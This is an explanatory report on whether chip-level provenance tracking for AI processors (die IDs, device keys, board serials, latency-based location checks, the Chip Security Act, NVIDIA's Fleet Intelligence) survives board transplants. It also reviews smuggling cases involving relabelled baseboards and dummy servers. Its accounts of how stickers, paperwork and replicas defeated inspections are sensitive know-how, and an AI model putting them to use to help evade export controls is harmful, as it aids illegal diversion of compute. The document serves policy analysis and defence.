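# Can chip-level provenance tracking survive component harvesting and board transplants?

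## What carries a chip's identity, and what would it mean for tracking to survive?

Chip-level provenance tracking means giving each advanced processor an identity when it leaves the factory, then recording where it goes and who holds it until it is scrapped. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence through computing power include this idea. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which governments can count, unlike software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, describes a registry that would follow every state-of-the-art AI chip from fabrication to destruction, and likens it to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simpler version in which owners register their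 chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and the entry is updated with every sale. It rates this plan as highly feasible, with less than a year of work to set it up.

Both versions assume that the registered item stays intact. But AI hardware is assembled from parts, and people take it apart, sometimes to repair it and sometimes to hide where it came from.

Suppose a cloud company buys an NVIDIA H100, a processor for AI data centres, as a server card. The company enters the card in a chip registry (a record of which chips exist, who holds them and where they should be) under the serial number on its sticker. Some months later, somebody moves the processor to a different card and sells that card abroad. The processor works as it did before. Which records still identify it?

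The registry entry lists a number printed on a sticker, which is still on the card the processor was removed from. That card may be in a drawer at the cloud company, where an inspector who only compared stickers with registry entries would find nothing missing. But the processor had other identifiers besides the sticker, and some of them went abroad with it.

### The layers, from the silicon outwards

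The die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, is central to a chip's identity. Factories make many dies at once on a disc called a wafer. They normally write a permanent number into each die while testing the wafer, before they cut it up. Engineers often call this die identifier an electronic chip ID, or ECID. It records the production lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates on that wafer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability*. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, very probably holds such a record for every AI chip it has made. This is a sensible inference from industry practice, but TSMC has not confirmed it.

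A die can also hold a device key, a secret cryptographic key that the chip uses to prove its identity. A checker sends a challenge, the chip signs it, and the checker verifies the signature against a public certificate. NVIDIA engineers write in Communications of the ACM that every H100 has its own key pair and certificate. The factory burns the private key into fuses on the chip, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the software vendor Edgeless Systems. Using a signed statement to prove hardware's identity or state to a remote checker is called attestation. NVIDIA built it so that customers could confirm they are dealing with a genuine GPU in a known state before handing over confidential data, not to find chips whose holders want to keep them hidden.

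The silicon itself can also identify a chip, because random manufacturing variation makes each die slightly different. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns this variation into a response specific to one chip. A GPU fingerprint relies on the same variation, but software measures it from the processor's behaviour.

The die sits inside a package, the housing that holds one or more dies and connects them to a board. In an AI processor, the package also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, beside the processor die. The server-module version of the H100 has five such stacks, according to NVIDIA. In the next generation, Blackwell, the analysis firm TechInsights found two processor dies and eight stacks in one package, with each stack made of eight memory dies above a controller die. That makes 74 dies in a package that customs officials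 would count as one chip. A scheme that assigns one identifier per chip therefore has to specify which die carries it.

An H100's HBM shares the processor's package, so a transplant normally moves both, and the memory's history comes with the processor's. On a gaming card, each memory chip has its own package, which the manufacturer solders to the board separately. When Chinese workshops rebuilt gaming cards for AI work, as Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* reported, they had to move the processor and memory chips as separate parts. As a result, a rebuilt gaming card can contain parts with several different histories.

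The package has its own markings, which include visible text and small square codes that cameras can read. An engineer at Amkor, a packaging company, told Semiconductor Engineering that each substrate (the base on which the dies sit) arrives with a grid of 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 dots that encodes its lot and its position on the original panel. Cameras scan the grid at every step of assembly. At the end, the factory scribes a second code on the outside of the package and links it to the first, so the finished package can be traced through its whole manufacturing history. Factories do this for quality control, but a tracking scheme could use the same linked codes.

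The next level is the board, meaning the circuit board, card or server module that packages are soldered to. It carries most of the identifiers people use from day to day. A guide from NVIDIA (2023) to finding the serial number "of an NVIDIA GPU" directs owners to a bar-coded sticker near the card's mounting bracket, and shows how to read the same number through software or through the small management computer built into many servers. But in the manual for nvidia-smi, its monitoring program, NVIDIA defines the serial number as the one printed on the board and warns that several GPUs on one board may share it. Boards with more than one GPU are common enough. The one in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* carries two GPUs, each with two compute dies and eight stacks of memory.

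The everyday phrase "GPU serial number" doesn't distinguish the processor from its board, which is harmless in normal use because the two stay together. The records don't clearly separate them either. In the guide's sample server output, the entry for the GPU board has a part number but no serial number, while the entry for the GPU device has a serial number. Someone compiling a registry from such output could easily mistake this number for the processor's. NVIDIA calls the board's serial number unique and immutable, but it still stays with the old board if the processor is moved to a new one.

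The nvidia-smi manual lists two further numbers, a "UUID" that matches no physical label and a 64-bit per-device identifier. Either might serve a registry better than the serial number. But the manual's definitions don't name the component that stores these values, so it is unclear whether they would stay with a processor moved to a new board. The manual does place the infoROM on the board. This small memory holds configuration and state data, including a log from which the software reads total operating time.

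Software may have no board serial number to read on gaming cards. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a contributor looked through output that other users had posted and found that gaming boards always reported their serial number as not available. The contributor noted that many companies make these cards, so they would have to coordinate to create a common numbering system. This is one user's observation.

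The server adds a chassis serial number and the slot and tray in which the GPU sits. These describe a position, so they apply equally to any GPU installed there later. The outermost layer is the carton and the paperwork, including shipping labels, invoices and customs declarations. This layer is easy to forge, and forged documentation is common enough among counterfeit parts that Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014) give it its own category in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*. It is also the only layer that normally names a person or a company. A die identifier can be traced to a spot on a wafer and a board serial number to a product, but the owner's name appears only in separate records.

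After the move in the opening case, the layers stand like this:

| Layer | Identity it can carry | Where that identity is now | What reading it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Die identifier, device key, manufacturing variation | Abroad, inside the processor | Power and access to the hardware |
| Package | Printed text and codes | Abroad, unless someone has changed them | A clear view, which the cooler usually blocks |
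| Board | Sticker, stored serial number, infoROM | In the drawer; the new card has its own | A glance or a scanner for the sticker, software for the rest |
| Server | Chassis number, slot | At the cloud company | A look at the rack, or software |
| Carton and paperwork | Buyer, seller, declared destination | In the files, unchanged | Access to the files |

The last column is roughly the inverse of the third, because the layers that stay with the processor are harder to read. A customs officer with a scanner can read the outer layers of a boxed card in seconds, but those are the layers that get separated from the processor.

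### Words for taking hardware apart

Harvesting means removing working components from one product for use in another. A board transplant moves a packaged chip from its original board to a different one, as happened to the H100 above. Desoldering frees the package by melting the solder that holds it. Large processors connect to their boards through a grid of small solder balls, and reballing replaces those balls so that the package can go onto a board again. Repair shops do all of this for ordinary reasons, so a transplant does not prove bad intent.

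Two other terms do involve deceit. Remarking means changing the text or codes on a package so that the part appears to be, for example, a faster grade or a newer batch. A recycled part is a used component that someone sells or presents as new. The two often go together. In a 2014 survey of the trade, Guin and colleagues found that recycled and remarked parts made up more than 80% of reported counterfeit incidents. The US Defense Department's definition of a counterfeit part, reproduced in Mobility Engineering's *Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, includes both "used electronic parts represented as new" and the false identification of a serial number, lot number or date code.

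Much of the evidence on moved chips comes from this earlier work against counterfeits, and it only partly fits the AI problem. A defence contractor who buys a recycled part is the victim of the deception and has good reason to test what arrives. The buyer of a smuggled AI processor may know exactly what it is and where it came from, while the regulator doesn't know and never handles the chip. If the seller abroad had offered the H100 honestly, as a used processor on a replacement card with its original markings intact, it would not have been counterfeit under the Defense Department's definition, but the registry would still have lost track of it.

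### What "survive" could mean

Asking whether tracking survives a transplant runs together at least four questions, and the H100 gets a different answer on each.

One meaning of survival is persistence, where the identity still exists after the move. The board's serial number persists on a card that no longer has a processor, and the die identifier persists in the processor, since moving a package doesn't change the die inside it. Every number in both a board registry and a die registry could therefore still exist, but only the die registry's numbers would identify the part that does the computing.

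Binding concerns whether other hardware can copy the identity or claim it. A printed code is weak here because anyone with the right printer can produce another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* points out that identifiers can be duplicated or tampered with unless they are both unalterable and unclonable, and it includes die identifiers as well as optical codes. The number in a die's silicon is hard to rewrite, but a remote checker receives only a message containing a number and needs some reason to believe that the message came from that die. A device key provides one, because only a holder of the secret can sign a fresh challenge. Without a device key or similar proof, the checker can be fooled by a decoy, meaning hardware presented in place of the chip that should be there.

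An identity that passes both of those tests must also pass the test of observation, because it does no good if nobody reads it. Die identifiers generally need a powered device, so the identifier of a processor in a sealed box at a border generally cannot be read. With power and access, reading it can be cheap. When a 2013 revision of an industry test standard (IEEE 1149.1) gave the die identifier a standard place on the chip, IEEE-USA InSight put the price of the necessary tools at under $250, and suggested that buyers use them to compare the number inside with the markings outside. That helps a buyer who has the board, but not a regulator who does not know which building it is in. Attestation on the H100 has a similar limit, since the user's own software requests the signed report, and the new owner in the opening case has no reason to run it for a regulator. Some proposals therefore send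 people to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes random on-site inspections to check that the registered owner still controls the chip.

The last is attribution, or whether the identity leads to the most recent lawful holder. Nacicankaya separates two levels of accounting. At the first, the authorities know how much of the existing computing power they have tracked. At the second, they know which chips are missing and who last had custody of them. A complete list of dies from TSMC would provide much of what the first level needs. The second requires a record of which die went into which package, which package went onto which card, and who bought the card.

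Suppose inspectors find the transplanted H100 abroad, power it up and read its die identifier, which gives them a production lot and a position on a wafer. They can trace the chip to the cloud company if NVIDIA or its assemblers kept records linking each die to its card. If nobody kept those records and the registry holds only card serial numbers, the trail stops at the factory, even though the identifier is intact, genuine and readable. If a resale went unrecorded, the trail ends at a former owner who did nothing wrong. The chair of the group that wrote the 2013 standard compared die identifiers to the serial numbers on banknotes, which likewise help a bank identify stolen notes only if it listed the numbers before the robbery.

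The reverse can also happen. The inspectors might never find the processor, but one of them might visit the cloud company, ask to see the registered card running, and be handed the empty board from the drawer. Although no identity followed the processor, the visit still shows who last held it lawfully, and that holder now has to explain why it is missing.

How a scheme fares on each test depends on the layer it uses, and proposals often leave that choice open. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give every high-performance chip a cryptographic identifier "either embedded in hardware or linked to firmware" (low-level software stored in a device). If an H100 processor is removed from its card and sent abroad, an identifier in the die goes with it, while one tied to firmware stored on the card may stay behind. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*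 (2024), which also proposes an international chip registry, suggests adding a physical identifier to each chip during production, but says that how to do this cheaply without harming the chip is an open question.

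## Which tracking schemes exist for AI chips, and what does each one identify?

What a chip registry can track depends on the identifier it records. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a registry that might hold a unique identifier for each chip, the company that bought it, the site or country where it runs, and other details. Brass and Aarne credit the idea to Shavit and to Baker. They leave the choice of identifier fairly open, but their example is a serial number, which on an NVIDIA data-centre card belongs to the board rather than the chip.

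The paper also uses "asset" to mean a GPU chip, a graphics card or a server, depending on the context. This is usually harmless, but it leaves unclear which part a registry should track once a processor has been removed from its card. A registry that started from the foundry's production record would track the die.

Brass and Aarne compare chip tracking to the registers that phone networks keep. Every mobile phone has a unique number, which it sends to the network when it connects, and the network blocks the phone if the number is on a list of stolen handsets. A phone is of little use without a network, so it eventually has to send its number, but a GPU can do its calculations without contacting anyone. Its registry entry therefore stays the same until somebody reports a change or goes to check.

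### Timing a chip's answer

Location verification checks remotely where a device is. IAPS groups the methods by their source of evidence. In the first, the device works out its position from satellite signals and reports it. This is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals, and real ones may not reach inside a data centre. In the second, the device reports which phone masts or wifi routers are in range, though an AI chip would typically need an added antenna to detect them. The third measures how long the device takes to answer servers at known locations. Its error is much larger, roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but it is harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware.

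A timed check begins when a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs this challenge with its device key and sends the signature back. The landmark notes how long the exchange took and checks the signature against the certificate on file for that chip. Because the signal had to travel there and back, and cannot have gone faster than some known maximum speed, the time sets a limit on the distance:

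distance ≤ (round-trip time × signal speed) ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 kilometres to the greatest possible distance.

If a chip belongs in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, the landmark could be just across the water in Singapore. If a correctly signed answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip was at most 400 kilometres from the landmark (4 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond, halved for the round trip). It cannot have answered from Hainan or mainland China, because Sanya, on Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and the mainland is further still.

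| Round-trip time | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum | Does this rule out Sanya? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal went no faster than light in fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The 15-millisecond row shows why the assumed speed matters. The larger distance is the safe one because no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum. A verifier could get more precise locations by allowing for typical delays on the public internet. But IAPS notes that private fibre lines can be faster than the public internet, so the method would lose some of its security.

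The 30-millisecond answer could have come from Sanya, or from Johor over a congested line, because routers and the time the chip takes to sign both add delay. A slow answer therefore does not prove that the chip is far away, though a fast one does prove that it is near. IAPS still suggests that regulators investigate if a chip that has answered in 4 milliseconds for a year suddenly takes 30, while acknowledging that the data centre may only have changed its connection.

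This is why Brass and Aarne treat smuggling as an easier problem than finding a chip anywhere in the world. Export controls only require evidence that the chip is outside certain countries, and Johor is far enough from China to leave a wide margin. Hanoi would be harder because it is roughly 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. Even with a landmark next door to the data centre, the chip's response would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds at fibre speed, including the time taken to sign it.

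Cost estimates differ. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme against smuggling would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cheaper scheme presumably uses fewer landmarks or borrows existing ones. A demonstration on H100 chips ran on ordinary Google cloud servers. Both sums are small compared with the $1 billion of NVIDIA chips that secretly reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in the Transformer article.

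This calculation gives the distance to whatever device replied. If the landmark in Singapore sent an ordinary ping, any computer in Johor could return it in time, so the result would not show that the intended chip was there. Adding the card's serial number to the reply would not help much, since anyone who has handled the card can copy it. The signature ties the reply to the intended chip, but it has to be part of the reply that the landmark times. Otherwise the check shows that the chip exists and that some device is nearby, but not that they are the same device.

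A properly built timing check identifies the die that holds the key, which helps with tracking after a transplant. An H100 moved to another card and sold abroad would still sign a challenge, and if the key had stayed secret, a registry that listed its certificate would match the response to the right entry.

However, the new owner has to let the chip respond. Brass and Aarne describe their scheme as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, and say it would not allow one-sided monitoring. But they suggest that regulators could treat a missing response as suspicious, and that future chips might shut down or slow down when nobody can verify their location, much as some printer cartridges don't work in the wrong region.

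### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the main attempt to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The original deadline was 180 days after the bill became law. An August 2025 amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended this to a year and specified a mechanism that "permits location verification".

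The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the new wording, which requires a mechanism that enables "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism can consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, with Commerce choosing among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals.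 A company attestation here appears to mean a declaration by the company, not the signed hardware report that engineers call an attestation.

Each option would check a different layer. Inspectors taking an inventory would most easily read stickers, which identify boards. A company's declaration would be part of the paper record. Only a signed and timed ping would identify the die. The Act therefore doesn't settle what the United States would be tracking, and Commerce could comply with it in ways that would miss the transplanted H100. Rehman objects instead to the word "periodic", because predictable inspections give the owner a chance to prepare. Rehman would make them random or very short-notice, as in nuclear inspections.

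As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill would require a company with an export licence to report credible information that a product was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Tampering includes "efforts to disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent location verification mechanisms". The clause doesn't mention moving a chip to another board. That omission would hardly matter for an H100 sold abroad, because the exporter would still have to report the chip if it learned that it was in the wrong place or with the wrong user.

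It is less clear whether a repair counts as tampering. Suppose a technician moves a processor from a broken card to a working one in the same data centre, for the same owner. If the security mechanism is a key in the die, it keeps working and nobody has circumvented anything. If the mechanism is a tag or a separate security chip on the old card, the technician has separated the processor from it. The same repair could therefore be routine maintenance under one mechanism and reportable tampering under another, and a repair shop can't tell from the clause which it is.

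The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Negotiators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes, and Rehman expected the final text that month. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting advanced chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Political Wire doesn't list the bills, so the endorsement improves the prospects of chip measures in general but isn't evidence that this Act will be included.

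### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA runs its own tracking scheme, Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor how their chips perform across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

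On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and lets customers verify "the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive told senators that the company had developed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

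The announcement doesn't name the identifier that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool reads. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, NVIDIA offered the tool in a May blog post as a free, open-source service for viewing a fleet of GPUs across the world, monitoring their health and cryptographically verifying their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool uses server telemetry and communications latency, the delay that timing methods measure, to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

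The cryptographic check is very probably the attestation that NVIDIA already builds into its data-centre GPUs. But an integrity check can confirm that a GPU is genuine and runs unaltered firmware without recording which GPU it is. Fleet Intelligence may identify each GPU by storing its certificate, or it may use the board's serial number, as ordinary monitoring software does. If the new owner of the transplanted H100 enrolled it, a tool that recorded certificates would match the processor to its earlier record, while one that relied on board serial numbers would list it as a new card.

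Most buyers of smuggled processors won't enrol them in NVIDIA's monitoring programme. NVIDIA's new rule covers neoclouds outside the United States and relies on what those companies want from NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join the programme to qualify as official partners. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would promise to use the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. Someone who buys a used processor on an unofficial board doesn't need partner status or NVIDIA's approval.

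The rule should have more effect where chips go missing. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool's records feed the government's audits. An enrolled neocloud that sold off GPUs would therefore have to account for their absence from its fleet. NVIDIA also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

### The dispute over feasibility

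Supporters of the Chip Security Act have said from the beginning that the tracking technology exists. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, published before the bill's introduction, that NVIDIA's chips already had much of what tracking requires. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to the working prototypes on H100s and quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

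In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full technical review before any mandate. They warned that the tracking rules could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". Transformer, which reported the letter, also noted an argument that 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer in response that NVIDIA's own documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. A firmware update doesn't require a new chip, and IAPS thought six months might be enough. The trade groups also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, and it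 is hard to see how anyone could meet that condition without deploying the technology.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location verification is unreliable and would be ineffective at scale. It also compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government access and in which a researcher found a major flaw in 1994. The comparison fits a remote off-switch better than a timing check, which only requires the chip to sign a number. But foreign customers may not care about the distinction, and NVIDIA has publicly worried about losing their trust.

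In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that representatives of NVIDIA, the association's best-known member, had never put anything in writing but had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm this.

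Foster is a cosponsor describing a private conversation, so his account is weak evidence by itself, but NVIDIA's announcement less than three weeks later supports it considerably. A company that requires its customers to verify the identity and location of their GPUs can hardly consider the task infeasible, at least where the customer cooperates. The association may still be right about other cases. It also represents other chipmakers, whose products may lack the necessary keys, and customers' willing use of a tool doesn't show whether it would work against someone trying to deceive it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, examines whether location verification would be worth its cost to enforcement agencies.

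Both sides have argued mainly about where a chip is, and much less about whether "the chip" means the processor or the board that holds it. NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence, Huang's testimony and the bill's list of tampering all fail to mention moving a processor to a new board. Commerce could accept every technical claim the supporters make and still end up with a system that tracks boards rather than processors.

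## What has been documented of AI hardware being relabelled, harvested and moved to new boards?

In the main smuggling cases to reach American courts, people disguised AI hardware by changing its stickers, cartons and paperwork. The evidence of processors being moved to new boards comes from journalists and repairers, and mostly concerns gaming cards.

The evidence varies in strength. A guilty plea is an admission that a court has accepted, while an indictment or criminal complaint contains only unproven allegations by prosecutors and agents. Journalists who investigate a workshop can confirm that a practice exists, but rarely how common it is. Analysts sometimes infer a practice from trade patterns and industry contacts without having seen it.

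### New labels on the same boards

Operation Gatekeeper was a US investigation into a network that bought NVIDIA processors in the United States and smuggled them to China. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s (a later version of the H100 with more memory). Their shipping papers misdescribed the goods and hid who would receive them. The plea therefore covers false paperwork but doesn't establish that anyone relabelled the hardware.

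False paperwork seems to have been enough for the first shipment. The Wire China, which reviewed the court documents, reported that Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs, so if the boards were full, Hsu paid about $22,500 per GPU. He told Lenovo that the final user was American. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

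In February 2025, Bureau of Industry and Security agents stopped the next shipment, which Hsu was trying to send out through Atlanta. He then turned to a group of warehouses around New York, where investigators say the relabelling took place.

This account comes from two criminal complaints, so it is still an allegation. The U.S. Department of Justice has published the complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, who is accused of hiring the workers. On 12 May 2025, an undercover agent spent about an hour in a New Jersey warehouse watching two men put new stickers on NVIDIA baseboards. The stickers had new barcodes and the name "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents could not find anywhere else. One of the men told the agent that they had to cover all the NVIDIA labels for "export purposes". In the workers' group chat, somebody explained that the new labels had to hide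 both the NVIDIA trademark and the barcode.

When agents returned the next day, the cartons also had new serial numbers, product numbers and square codes, and labels describing the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. A New York shipping company had used similar descriptions in its export filings since March and declared the goods needed no licence.

The second complaint concerns Benlin Yuan, who ran a data-centre services company in Virginia. After agents removed the relabelled goods, the people waiting for the shipment thought a thief had taken it and agreed to pay $1 million to get it back. Prosecutors accuse Yuan of organising the team that checked the goods before the payment. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and in early 2026 The Wire China reported that they faced a jury trial in Houston.

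The new labels also kept the government from identifying some of the hardware. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the sworn statement of a Commerce Department agent, lists everything the Bureau detained, worth about $30.3 million. The list includes 91 H200 baseboards, 20 baseboards for the older A100 processor, and 23 baseboards of "unknown part and model due to label modifications". Agents could not identify about one in six of these baseboards, even with the boards in storage.

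The smugglers apparently could. Yuan's team arrived with photographs of the relabelled boards and an inventory of what they should find, which makes it possible to compare the two lists:

| Smugglers' inventory | Government's list |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 unidentified baseboards |
| 14 cards | 14 boxes, each with 10 H200s |
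| 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards | 31 servers |

If the 23 unidentified boards held A100s, the lists agree on every line. This is an inference from the totals, and the two sides clearly used different words for the same things. But it suggests that the stickers hid the boards from outsiders while their owners kept accurate track of them.

Agents had less trouble with a separate batch of 85 GPUs, which passed through the office of Yuan's company. An employee cooperating with the investigation removed the NVIDIA labels as instructed and gave the labels to agents. According to Fox, Yuan did not want the replacement labels put on, and the employee believed this was because they would look suspicious. The GPUs turned up at a warehouse in New Jersey on a pallet labelled "Contactor controllers", a type of electrical part. Their paperwork gave the destination first as Germany and then as Taiwan.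 On 10 June agents opened all 26 boxes and identified 85 A100s.

Investigators also identified the Singapore company that had bought that batch and the American retailer that had sold it. They used business records and had an informant who had photographed the boxes and kept the labels. The case is therefore poor evidence that an inspector who simply came across the pallet could have traced it.

Changing a sticker does not alter the hardware, and in the government's account the workers left the processors on their boards, so the die identifiers, device keys and stored serial numbers should have been unchanged. Even a registry of board serial numbers could have matched these goods if somebody had powered up the boards and read the numbers through software. No tracking system led agents to the warehouse. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at IAPS, told The Wire China that a person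 had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart".

### Serial numbers on dummy servers

The Gatekeeper labels allegedly helped hardware leave the country unnoticed. In a larger case, prosecutors say labels concealed that hardware had already left.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, the group arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian company that was standing in for buyers in China. The servers, often assembled in the United States, allegedly went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company, and on to China in unmarked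 boxes. More than $510 million worth allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff and the Commerce Department both wanted to check the servers that the company in Southeast Asia had supposedly bought. Prosecutors allege that the group stocked a warehouse with thousands of physical replicas, according to *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026). Before a Commerce inspection in December 2025, Sun and a broker allegedly removed and reattached labels and serial-number stickers, then packed the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. They needed no tool more specialised than a household appliance, and a surveillance camera filmed them.

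It is not clear from these accounts whether the stickers came off the real servers. If they did, the inspector would have found the expected serial numbers in the expected warehouse, but on replicas. The numbers would have persisted, been observed and led to the right customer. They would have failed only on binding, because a serial number printed on a sticker can be moved to another machine. The replicas did not work, so the deception depended on nobody asking to see them run.

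Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea greatly strengthens the evidence that a smuggling scheme existed. The details about replicas and stickers still come from the indictment, and the reports of the plea don't show that he admitted each of them.

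Of the other two defendants, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and the company said in August that none of its current top managers had known of the diversions.

### Gaming processors on server cards

Board transplants are an established business in China, but the processors come from gaming cards. The RTX 4090 was NVIDIA's most powerful gaming card when the United States restricted its sale to China in late 2023. Around that time, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese factories were taking these cards apart and mounting their processors and memory on new boards with different coolers. Similar reports followed in 2025 about the card's successor, the RTX 5090.

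The factories gave gaming cards new boards and coolers so that they would fit in servers. A top gaming card has a very thick cooler that blows much of its heat into the surrounding case, which is fine for one card in a desktop computer. A server may hold eight cards side by side, so each has to be thin and push its heat out of the back. Some rebuilt RTX 4090s also have 48 gigabytes of memory instead of NVIDIA's original 24, which lets them run larger AI models.

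This is direct reporting, supported by photographs and video of the work, so there is little reason to doubt that factories convert cards. The reports are much weaker evidence of how many. A photograph of a workshop full of dismantled cards shows that the operation is more than a hobby, but not whether the factories have converted thousands of cards or hundreds of thousands.

A converted card with doubled memory is harder to trace than the transplanted H100, because at least some of its memory chips came from somewhere else, perhaps from another dismantled card. A registry would have to track either the processor alone or every part separately.

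Repairers have found cards, sold as complete RTX 4090s, that had no processor or memory under the cooler. These were plausibly original boards left over after their chips were moved to new ones, though a repairer who receives one card cannot prove where its parts went. Such a card looks right from the outside and may still have a genuine sticker.

Repairers have described other fakes in which an older NVIDIA processor had been given the markings of a newer one, or in which the processor was an imitation die that did nothing. These reports usually concern one card at a time, so they are good evidence that GPUs have been remarked, but they don't show how often. The victims are mostly ordinary buyers, but an inspector who opened one of these cards and trusted the text on the chip would also record a processor that isn't there.

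### What the repair trade shows

If anyone is moving H100s between boards, repairers are the most likely to be doing it, because they have the equipment and a steady supply of broken hardware. NVIDIA told Gerut that it provides no service or support for systems diverted to China, so the owners of those systems have to find help elsewhere.

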